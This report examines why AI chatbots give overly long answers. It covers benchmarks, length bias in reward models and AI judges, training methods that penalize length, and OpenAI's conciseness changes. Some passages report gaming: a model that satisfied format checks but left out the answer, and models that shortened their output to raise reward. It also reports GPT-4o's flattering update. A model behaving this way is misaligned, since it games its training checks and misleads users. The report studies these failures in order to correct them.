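Newer models do not consistently add more excess text in YapBench. Among 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and overall score was 0.21, which could easily be chance in a sample this small (p ≈ 0.12) and would explain only about 4% of the variation. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest overall score. But GLM-4.7 scored 66, down from 1,427 for the older GLM-4.5, so a developer can greatly reduce the excess in a later model.

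Turning on reasoning before the answer also had inconsistent effects on YapBench scores, which are based only on the text users see. It barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's score, halved DeepSeek-V3.2's and tripled that of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a much steeper trend, which the research group Epoch AI measured in 2025. On benchmark questions, average output grew each year by a factor of about 2.2 for ordinary models and 5 for reasoning models. The second figure probably includes reasoning that users never see. Benchmark questions can also be difficult, so a longer answer may contain useful working. Output can therefore grow quickly on hard problems while answers to simple questions gain little padding.

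YapBench's published table includes only models released by the end of 2025, so it can't confirm or refute the complaints about Opus 5. No one seems to have published a comparable measurement of excess text in models from late 2026.

### How generated answers compare with reference answers

In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) compared the lengths, in tokens, of 12 older models' answers and reference answers. They used 1,024 questions from each of five question sets. People wrote most of the reference answers, and the rest came from Google's search results. The researchers chose mainly factual and practical questions, because it is hard to say how long an answer to a question of opinion should be.

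The next table divides the average length of three models' answers by the average length of the reference answers.

| Question set | Reference length in tokens | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOLLY (varied instructions) | 68.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 7.9 |
| GooAQ (Google searches) | 27.4 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 19.5 |
| MS MARCO (Bing searches) | 22.8 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 30.0 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 7.1 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 94.6 |
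| TweetQA (tweets) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 98.9 |

Poddar and colleagues sorted the models into three groups. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were mostly one to three times as long as the references. Answers from GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2, Mistral and several others were mostly three to ten times as long, and those from Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi-3 were often more than ten times as long.

These ratios can make a small excess look large. GPT-4o mini's answers about tweets were 5.7 times as long as the references but only about 19 tokens longer, less than a typical sentence. Its answers to Google searches had a slightly lower ratio, 5.2, but were about 115 tokens longer. The number of extra words is a better guide than the ratio to whether an answer wastes a reader's time.

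The highest ratios probably reflect models that failed to stop generating text. Phi-3-mini averaged 1,672 tokens on questions whose reference answers averaged four tokens, and the researchers cut off every answer at about 2,000 tokens. Readers would surely dislike 1,600 irrelevant tokens, but a malfunction like this is weak evidence about the answers that current chatbots give.

Two of the researchers labeled parts of 500 answers to find out what the extra text contained. The shortest sufficient answer made up about 42% of the text. Additional helpful information made up 21%, irrelevant text 18%, explanations 11.5%, and conversational phrases such as closing offers 5.2%. About 2% was repetition, the hardest category to separate from the others. Much of the other 58% was explanation or context that some readers would want, so not all of it was padding.

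The closing offers and friendly introductions that people complain about are easy to notice, but removing all of them would have shortened these answers by only about 5%. Their position may matter more than their length. In about 19% of the answers, the reader had to look past other text, usually conversational, to find the core answer.

### Why an answer can win a comparison and annoy people in daily use

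Someone comparing two answers about Jupiter may enjoy an extra fact about the Great Red Spot. After reading dozens of answers with similar additions, the same person may just want the answer. At 240 words a minute, 150 unnecessary words take about 38 seconds to read. That is easy to ignore once, but it adds up to more than 12 minutes a day for someone who reads 20 such answers.

A simple formula can illustrate this. Suppose that a certain kind of extra text gives the reader a benefit of 1 the first time, and 10% less each time they see it again, while reading it always costs 0.4. On the nth occasion, its net value is

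0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.4.

In the first comparison, the longer answer is worth 0.6 more, so the reader prefers it. By the tenth occasion, adding the extra text does more harm than good, and after 23 occasions the reader would have been better off without any of it. These numbers are invented. Some extra text stays useful, such as a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, even if the reader has seen other warnings.

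Something similar may have happened with flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users and agreed with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, it tried the model on a small group of users, and their ratings, choices between answers and amount of use looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

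In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, quotes a more specific guess from the journalist Kelsey Piper. Piper compared the GPT‑4o update to New Coke, a 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests but angered many customers. Piper suggested that flattering answers probably win single comparisons but become too much when every answer flatters.

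OpenAI's statements are about flattery, not length, but applying them to long answers is a reasonable inference because a thorough-looking answer can also make a good first impression. However, OpenAI did not show that repeated exposure caused users to dislike the flattery. It said that its tests lacked the right measurements, and a small group of testers may not have had the conversations in which flattery was most obvious. Length is also easier to notice than excessive agreement, so users might penalize it sooner.

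*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) provides some direct evidence that people's opinions of an answer change after they use it. The study collected ratings when people received answers and again later. The two ratings often differed, and participants frequently changed their minds after acting on an answer, especially about its accuracy and relevance. The study did not test length, and people may have revised their ratings because they discovered mistakes rather than because they tired of the style.

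The developers who went back to Opus 4.6 are closer to the case in question, since they had used a wordy model for real work before rejecting it. But the two models differ in many other ways, and users who were happy with Opus 5 had less reason to post. No published experiment seems to have changed only the length of the answers people get over weeks of normal use, so the idea that people vote for long answers but eventually tire of them remains plausible but untested.

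## How training can make answer length fit the request

Developers train chatbots on votes and ratings, so a slight average preference for longer answers can lengthen every reply, even when a request needs only one line. Training can also correct this, but a correction that treats all requests alike removes useful explanation along with padding. Several recent methods instead compare an answer's length with that of other answers to the same prompt. In tests, these methods shorten answers with little loss of measured quality, although most of those measurements come from AI judges, which can also be biased by length.

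### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Training on human preferences often has two stages. First, a reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it scores two answers r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), as in the chatbot rankings. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

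The second stage can magnify a small preference. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs and the reward model learns nothing else. It will score the longer answer about 0.23 higher, because the logistic function σ(0.23) is about 0.557. In theory, the best trade-off between score and drift multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/w), where r is the answer's score and w is the weight of the drift penalty. With w = 0.04, if two answers start out equally likely, the longer one ends up about 300 times as likely as the other. Real training stops well short of this, but it pushes in the same direction for every prompt, because the longer answer scores 0.23 higher whether the question is about the largest planet or the cause of the seasons.

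The 55.7% and 0.04 figures come from *A Long Way to Go*, an early demonstration of the problem by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and pairs of AI replies in which one came from a prompt designed to produce a worse answer (RLCD).

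| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the data | Average tokens before and after training | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores within each band. On WebGPT, the trained model's answers scored hardly any better than the original model's answers of similar length, and only 2% of the overall gain came from something other than length. That figure is a rough estimate because few answers from the two models were similar in length. In a second run, a stronger drift penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share was 15%.

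For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a fixed length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. The resulting models beat the original ones about as often as the normally trained models did. The judges were OpenAI models rather than people, and a bias toward longer answers may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. On WebGPT, training on length gave answers that averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48%. Rewarding length seems to have changed what the answers said as well as how long they were.

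A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could in principle learn when people want brevity, but the ones Singhal and colleagues studied mostly didn't. Among answers to the same WebGPT prompt, length and score had a correlation of 0.72, even though people had chosen the longer answer only slightly more than half the time. Length was apparently the easiest pattern to learn. Throughout training, the models gave the two answers in most pairs similar scores. The pairs with large score gaps were mainly ones in which people had chosen the longer answer, and when a large gap favored the answer people had rejected, that answer was usually the longer one.

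The researchers also balanced the data so that the longer answer was preferred only half the time. This worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the original model's, and beat those of the normally trained model 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the reward model trained on the balanced data picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and score stayed at 0.62.

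### What has changed since 2023

Newer reward models depend less on length. *PIKA* (2025) reports a test in which a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. It picked the longest answer for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. Some recent reward models even give lower scores to long correct solutions to math problems, as the first section described.

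Training still tends to lengthen answers. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The model's average answer to a set of difficult Russian prompts grew from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. When they used reinforcement learning with only a reward model's score, the chatbot began to add its own questions and answer them too.

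The same reward model can penalize length too much for one kind of request and reward it too much for another. In tests by Fein and colleagues, Skywork-Llama-8B was one of the models that gave long mathematics solutions lower scores, but its scores for answers to the same general prompt rose slightly with length (a correlation of 0.13). In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) used this reward model to train two chatbots on open-ended prompts, and the chatbots' output, including hidden reasoning, grew by about 10%.

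Answer length depends on more than the reward. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), some training algorithms favor certain lengths because of how they combine the errors on individual tokens. The choice of training problems can also make answers longer or drastically shorter.

### Uniform penalties and penalties that depend on the request

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every word:

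r − λL,

where r is the reward model's score, L is the number of words and λ is the penalty per word. An alternative penalizes only the words beyond a target length T(x), which depends on the prompt x:

r − λ max(0, L − T(x)).

The following example uses invented scores and λ = 0.02. The target is 300 words for the explanation and 40 for the fact.

| Answer | Original score | With uniform penalty | With target length |
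|---|---|---|---|
| Complete explanation, 300 words | 8 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Partial explanation, 60 words | 4 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Long answer to factual question, 300 words | 8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Short answer to factual question, 40 words | 7 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

Without a penalty, the long answer to the factual question scores one point higher than the short one, as it might with a reward model that slightly favors length. Both penalties correct this. But the uniform penalty also makes the partial explanation score higher than the complete one, so training would teach the chatbot to leave out useful information. The target-length penalty doesn't lower the complete explanation's score.

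A developer could make the uniform penalty work here by choosing a smaller λ. Any value between about 0.004 and 0.017 ranks the better answer first for both requests. Finding a single value gets harder as requests become more varied. Suppose someone asks for a detailed report, and a full one of 1,500 words scores 9 while a 300-word outline scores 6. The full report ranks first only if λ is below 0.0025, which is too small to keep the long answer to the factual question from ranking first. No single λ then works for all three requests, but separate targets of 40, 300 and 1,500 words do.

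The targets don't need to be precise. In the example, the complete explanation wins with any target above 100 words, and the short answer to the factual question wins with any target below 250. But the penalty should apply only to answers that are too long. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lists several published penalties, including one based on |L − T|, which also penalizes answers shorter than the target. Under that formula, a good 10-word answer to the factual question would lose 0.6 points for being 30 words under its target, which would encourage padding.

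Li and colleagues describe a second problem with subtracting a penalty for every word. When a chatbot can't find a better answer to a hard question, it can still raise its score by writing less. At every penalty strength they tested, models trained this way quickly shortened their output and got worse at the task. A target length limits this shortcut, because shortening an answer that is already below the target doesn't raise the score.

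### Where a target length could come from

People could set the target lengths directly. Crowdworkers did something similar in Kaisser and colleagues' search study, where three workers chose the best answer length for each query. For a quarter of the queries, no two of them agreed. Averaging more opinions would help, but it would cost too much for the thousands of prompts used in training.

A cheaper way to set a target length for a prompt is to use the length of a good reference answer, written by a person or a stronger model. Any padding in the reference makes the target too long. YapBench's shortened references would avoid this for simple questions, but they cover only 304 prompts.

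A developer could also train a small model on examples from people or reference answers to predict the target length for each new prompt. The model would repeat any consistent bias in those examples.

When users state a length, that length is the best target. Models don't always hit it, partly because they misjudge how much they have written. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked three small models to estimate the length of their own summaries and found that the errors grew as the summaries got longer. When asked to summarize government reports in a set number of words between 100 and 400, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, missed the target by 61 words on average and came within 10 words of it only 6% of the time.

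The researchers then paused the model after sentences and inserted a running word count. The average error fell to 21 words, 47.5% of summaries came within 10 words of the target, and an AI judge found almost no change in quality. On general questions, models using the running count sometimes reached the requested length but gave worse answers, until further training corrected this. The method helps when someone asks for 200 words, but most people don't mention a length, so a chatbot also needs a sensible default for each request.

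### Tests of training that adapts to the prompt

For each training prompt, Tsymboi and colleagues compared the length of the chatbot's answer with that of a reference answer from a stronger, much larger model. The penalty starts when the chatbot's answer is about 10% longer than the reference and reaches its maximum at about 30%, where it cancels a positive reward entirely. With a 40-word reference, the penalty starts at about 44 words and reaches its maximum at about 52. With a 300-word reference, it starts at about 330 words and reaches its maximum at about 390. The team works at T-Tech, where their final model handles 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications.

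The next table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter model on difficult public prompts and on requests from inside the company. The scores are win rates against a fixed baseline.

| Training | Public prompts: score | Public prompts: tokens | Company requests: score | Company requests: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 74.9 | 1,388 | 54.8 | 308 |
| Plus direct preference optimization | 85.1 | 2,064 | 57.4 | 384 |
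| The same, with pairs that favor shorter answers | 85.6 | 2,010 | 57.1 | 375 |
| Reinforcement learning with length penalty | 82.7 | 1,274 | 59.1 | 362 |
| The same, with stronger drift penalty | 86.0 | 1,220 | 58.3 | 320 |

The final version's answers to the public prompts were 41% shorter than those from direct preference optimization and scored slightly higher. Its answers to the company's requests were only 17% shorter, but those answers were already much shorter before the reduction. A penalty that depends on the request should have this effect, because it removes little from answers that are already close to their references in length. An AI judge decided most of these comparisons, so the scores don't show whether the company's employees noticed or liked the difference.

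The same project also produced answers that were far too short. To make the chatbot better at following formatting instructions, the team first rewarded it only for passing automatic checks. In one case, the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would have allergies if one in five Americans has them, and the first letters of the lines had to spell "EXAMPLE". The chatbot wrote the seven letters but never gave the answer, 50. The team fixed this by also penalizing answers that passed the checks but scored below the larger model's average for quality.

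Other methods need no outside reference. They have the chatbot write several answers to the same prompt and compare their lengths. The method that Li and colleagues propose, GR³, multiplies the reward by

1/(1 + αL/M),

where M is the average length of the answers to that prompt and α sets the strength. Take α = 0.5 and the invented answers from before, with two answers to each request. The complete explanation scores 4.4 and the partial one 3.4, while the long answer to the factual question scores 4.3 and the short one 6.3. The formula picks the right winner both times without a target. And because it multiplies the reward, an answer that scores zero can't gain anything by being short.

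In their tests on mathematics problems, a single length limit suited easier problems better than hard ones. All token counts here include the model's reasoning. With a fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.5% on a set of mostly easier problems, and from 41.0% to 32.5% on a hard competition. GR³ scored 88.7% on the easier set using 2,405 tokens, compared with 5,788 for unrestricted training, and 44.0% on the competition using 8,760 tokens, compared with 12,885.

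Training that compares the lengths of answers to the same prompt can still reduce accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that penalizes only correct answers, according to how far each one is above or below the average length of correct answers to that problem. When Li and colleagues tested this kind of penalty, accuracy on the competition held at about 41%, but on the easier set it dropped to 76.0% with a weak penalty and 60.5% with a stronger one. The model had learned to reason too little about easy problems. Methods like this also need answers that are clearly right or wrong, which requests for advice or explanation don't have.

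This kind of training makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Weng and colleagues point out another risk, that a length penalty can push a good answer below the average, so that training discourages it. When they applied GR³'s penalty to stored groups of answers with finely graded scores, 11.7% of the answers moved from one side of the average to the other. Their method, QGLAS, first uses quality alone to decide which answers are above average. It then gives a bonus only to those shorter than that group's average length, and the bonus is larger when the answers in that group are close in quality.

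Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS with GR³ and with a method from NVIDIA, which reported in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) that it had reduced verbosity by 30% during training without losing accuracy. With each method set to cut output by about a third, QGLAS kept 98% to 102% of the average quality gain from training without length control, while the other two kept 68% to 76%. The researchers ran all three methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful. Their token counts also include hidden reasoning, so the answers users see may have shrunk by more or less than a third.

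GLM-4.7-Flash got worse at following precise instructions, even though large gains in creative writing and difficult dialogue raised its average score. On a test of this skill, it scored 53.0 before training, 40.1 after training without length control and 39.0 after training with QGLAS. QGLAS caused very little of the drop, but a user who asks for exactly three sentences might still be worse off than before training.

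QGLAS also relies entirely on the reward model to rank answers by quality. In the factual example, the long answer scores 8 and the short one 7. If these are the only two answers, the short one is below average and gets no bonus, so training makes the padding more likely. In a larger group with some bad answers, both would be above average and the short answer would get a bonus. But a strong length bias in the reward model would still affect training, so this kind of method works best with a reward model that has little bias.

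None of these experiments had users judge answers to simple factual questions separately from explanations. They show that training can shorten output without much loss on benchmarks, but not that people prefer the resulting lengths for each kind of request.

### Removing length from a reward model

Developers can also correct the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues did this without retraining it. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates a score from that list. The researchers averaged these lists for long correct answers and for short correct answers, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to get a direction p that represents length. They then replaced each h with

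h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p, and calculated the score from what was left.

They tested the correction in two ways. The first test measured how often a reward model scored a long correct solution to a math problem above a wrong one. In the second, the reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts, once with the correction and once without. An AI judge compared the two picks, with a statistical adjustment for length. A win rate above 50% means the correction led to better picks.

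| Reward model | Long correct solution beats wrong one, before → after | Win rate of corrected picks |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 51.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 46.2% |

DeBERTa's drop in the first test suggests that the correction worked. This older model had scored long solutions higher because they were long, and without that cue it could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones at either length. The three Skywork models improved on both tests, though Skywork-Llama-8B's gain in mathematics was small enough that it could be due to chance.

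AllenAI-Llama-8B improved the most in mathematics but chose worse answers to general prompts, a statistically significant decline. The way the researchers calculated a new length direction for the general prompts, from the longest and shortest of 64 answers, may explain this. The long and short solutions in the mathematics test were both correct, but nothing ensured that the long and short answers to general prompts were equally good, so removing the direction may also have removed some information about quality. A developer would therefore need to check the correction on each reward model and each kind of request.

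Fein and colleagues also compared their method with *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which estimates how scores change with length across many prompts and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts together, this calibration cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and for several models the correlation became negative. Fein and colleagues' method reduced the average same-prompt correlation to 0.04.

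Scores can rise with length across a set of prompts even when length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. This would happen if, for example, requests for explanations tended to get long answers with high scores and requests for facts got short answers with lower scores. Subtracting the overall trend from the scores would then penalize the longer of two equally good answers to the same question. Training depends on the comparison within each prompt, because the chatbot learns from which answers to that prompt score best.

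Even a perfect correction of this kind would only make the reward model neutral about length. It would stop scoring a 300-word answer about Jupiter higher for being long, but it wouldn't score a one-word answer higher for being the length the user wanted. To train the chatbot to give the one-word answer, developers would still need a target length or ratings from people who prefer short answers to such questions.

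### Length bias in AI judges

AI judges affect this training because developers use them to label pairs of answers for reward models and to score the finished chatbots. In the padding test described in the first section, Soumik found that three of five judges favored the longer answer and two slightly favored the shorter one. A developer who switched judges could therefore unintentionally change whether training favors longer or shorter answers.

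With more careful instructions, most judges favored length more. Soumik also asked each judge to reason step by step and score the answers on five criteria, including completeness, and showed the answers in both orders. The score for favoring length rose from −0.04 to 0.28 for GPT-4o and from −0.12 to 0.14 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also rose for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fell only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a separate set of comparisons, the same instructions raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5%. Judges can thus agree more with people while favoring length more, perhaps partly because the human voters also favored length.

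With only 50 pairs, chance could easily move one of these scores by 0.1, so Claude's original lean towards brevity may not be real. In 16 of the pairs, the version meant to be expanded came out shorter than the original, so the longer answer was the unpadded original. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, before the current models came out.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested newer judges, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practicing physicians and then ranked all eight answers. As mentioned in the first section, answers ranked 1.31 places higher per doubling of length, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list. Rubric scores also rose, by 0.59 points per doubling. In simulated consultations with patients, the gain in rank was larger, at 1.7 to 3.0 places depending on how much of the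 conversation the judges saw.

Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so there was no independent measure of whether the longer ones deserved their higher ranks. The researchers cite an earlier experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some AI judges still gave long answers high scores after the answers had been matched with unrelated questions, a result that better content can't explain. To find out how much of the 1.31 places is bias, researchers could double the length of the same medical answers without adding information and have the eight judges rank them again.

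## What developers have changed in their assistants

Conciseness tuning means trying to make an assistant's answers shorter. A developer can do this by retraining the model, writing guidelines for its behaviour, changing the hidden instructions it receives with each conversation, or giving users a setting. OpenAI has used all four methods to shape ChatGPT's style. It has described several recent models as more concise but has published few measurements. Those for GPT-5.5 Instant show a shorter answer in one example and longer answers on medical questions, and neither result includes users' preferences.

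### GPT-5.5 Instant

On May 5, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default model in ChatGPT. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the company promised less wordy answers that kept their substance, with less formatting and fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and emojis.

The 30.2% reduction in words comes from a single example in that announcement and is not an average. In the example, a user asked how to tell a coworker to "quit yapping all the time". GPT-5.3 Instant gave five things to say, a short comment on each, a list of things not to do and an offer to tailor a line to the coworker, in about 250 words. GPT-5.5 Instant also gave five things to say. It left out the comments, the list and the offer, which had taken up about 95 words, but added three tips and a closing thought about talkative people. A 30% cut to an answer of this length saves about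 20 seconds of reading.

OpenAI judged the new answer better. It called the old one more complete, especially in its advice on what not to do, but a little overbuilt for a casual question. That is a sensible view of how much text casual advice needs, but OpenAI both chose the example and judged it. The closing offer was probably padding for most people, but the warning that hints rarely work on chatty people was useful, at least to someone planning to drop hints.

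Another example in the announcement shows a much smaller cut in length. When a user asked for a new tea place to try, GPT-5.3 Instant listed seven places in about 230 words and GPT-5.5 Instant listed four in about 205. The newer model drew on the user's past chats to choose fewer places and say more about each. OpenAI included this example to demonstrate personalization, so it isn't a fair test of brevity either.

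In a third example, a user shares their working for an equation and asks, "look okay?" Both answers begin with yes, but the checking that follows shows that the solution is wrong. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the algebra mistake and solves the equation correctly. Either answer would have been shorter but wrong if it had stopped after the first line. The fault in GPT-5.5 Instant's answer is its order rather than its length, because someone who reads only the beginning will think the work is correct.

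### Longer answers to health questions

The same day, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which gives average answer lengths for four versions of HealthBench, the company's test of how well models answer health questions. The next table lists these lengths in characters.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2,208 | 2,145 | 1,724 | 1,922 |
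| HealthBench Hard | 2,181 | 2,022 | 1,693 | 1,794 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 2,200 | 2,186 | 1,717 | 1,919 |
| HealthBench Professional | 2,973 | 2,872 | 2,285 | 2,775 |

GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were 6% to 21% longer than those of the model it replaced. The largest increase was on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' use of the model. Answers had shrunk by 16% to 21% one model earlier, between GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant.

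These figures are consistent with the promise of tighter answers. A model that gives a shorter answer about a talkative coworker and a longer one about a clinical problem may be fitting length to the question better than one that shortens everything. But without average answer lengths for casual questions, we can't tell whether GPT-5.5 Instant does this in general.

OpenAI also adjusts HealthBench scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. The adjusted score is

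s − b(L − 2,000)/500,

where s is the original score out of 100 and L is the average length in characters. The number b is the deduction for each extra 500 characters, and answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. To estimate b, the company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings. It came to 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard, 2.99 on HealthBench, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional and only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, where every model already scored about 95.

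On the main test, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 3.0 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant before the adjustment for length and 1.8 points higher after it, so about 40% of the gain was associated with length. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 3.6 points lower than GPT-5.2 Instant before the adjustment and 1.0 point lower after it, so most of the apparent decline was associated with its shorter answers.

Like the length corrections for chatbot rankings, this adjustment can remove credit for useful text, and it doesn't show which length is best.

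Changes in length also make accuracy claims harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, but a model could achieve that just by making fewer claims. In the system card, OpenAI measures both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. The share of wrong claims is the better guide when length has changed, because a shorter answer has fewer chances to contain a mistake.

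### Other changes to the models

OpenAI continued to adjust the model's style after the launch. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, an update on May 28 reduced overly long or bullet-heavy replies. An update on June 24 made the model more likely to address every requirement in a request that had several, and to explain why a recommendation suited the user. The two goals are compatible if the model replaces padding with the missing content, but OpenAI gave no average lengths for either update, so it is unclear whether answers became longer or shorter.

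Some changes target a particular kind of padding. On March 16, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "If you want…". The same model's answer about the coworker, which OpenAI published in May, ends with an offer that begins with those words. However, OpenAI doesn't say when it generated the answer, so it may predate the update.

Changing a model's answer length can affect other behaviour. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, meant to improve response length. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew that version in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. It didn't say whether it had wanted longer or shorter answers, or why the flags increased.

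OpenAI's advice to software developers shows how its models' default style has changed. In its *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025), OpenAI promised less unnecessary verbosity, and it later described GPT-5.5 as more concise and direct by default. The descriptions of the newer models come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, *Using GPT-6* and *Using GPT-6.2*.

| Model | Default style, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
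| GPT-5.2 | Less unnecessary verbosity than before |
| GPT-5.5 | More concise and direct |
| GPT-5.6 | More concise than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tends towards detailed, formatted answers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | More concise and direct than earlier models |

Default answers got longer with GPT-6 Astra, so they have not become steadily shorter with each model. None of these descriptions includes an average length. They also concern models that developers build into their own products. When GPT-6 reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October, most of those conversations used the Sol and Luna versions instead of Astra.

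OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra got stronger results than earlier models in several evaluations while using substantially fewer output tokens. But output tokens include hidden reasoning, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean that the answers users see are shorter.

The October release also made word counts a less complete measure of what users have to get through. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 can combine text with diagrams, comparisons and working tools such as a bill splitter, or answer in simple text when that works best. A bill splitter might replace several paragraphs of arithmetic, but someone who only wanted to know each person's share could still find it excessive.

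### Written guidelines

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists being "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the default behaviours. Like Grice's maxim of quantity, this gives no word count, and it doesn't specify how much thoroughness a model should give up for efficiency when the two conflict.

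In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a "guideline" is an instruction that a model can set aside without an explicit request, because of cues in the conversation, background knowledge or the user's history. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a realistic pirate and so implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. This approach suits length defaults well. Someone who writes "quick question" hasn't set a limit but has strongly hinted at wanting a short answer, and someone who has asked three follow-up questions about the same step probably needs a fuller explanation. OpenAI says in its summary of that version that the style section covers everything from bullet points and code to voice conversations, where the best length also differs.

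OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), as revised that October, does not allow a user's preferences to override principles above the guideline level. OpenAI also commits to giving ChatGPT users easy access to reliable safety-critical information. A general preference for short answers should therefore not lead ChatGPT to leave out a warning about a dangerous drug interaction.

A model may not follow its developer's written guidelines. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, which includes guidance on style. These tests can check whether a model behaves as its developer wants, but someone still has to ask users whether the developer chose the right length.

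### System instructions and the verbosity parameter

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's conversation. Changing it is quicker than retraining the model. In January 2026, OpenAI used a new system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. OpenAI published no test results with this change to tone. A company can adjust answer length in the same way.

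Software developers who use OpenAI's models can also set a verbosity parameter, introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, to low, medium or high. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* explains that the parameter sets a general range of tokens at the system prompt level, and that instructions from the developer or user can still adjust an answer's length within that range. For programming tasks, the low setting gives shorter code with little commentary, while medium and high give longer code with explanations.

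A verbosity setting doesn't always have the effect developers expect. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one developer reports that the low setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. Another poster disagrees and describes the parameter as a hidden line that requests verbosity on a scale from 1 to 10, with low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 5. If this unofficial description is right, low and medium are only one step apart, and a developer could easily miss the difference.

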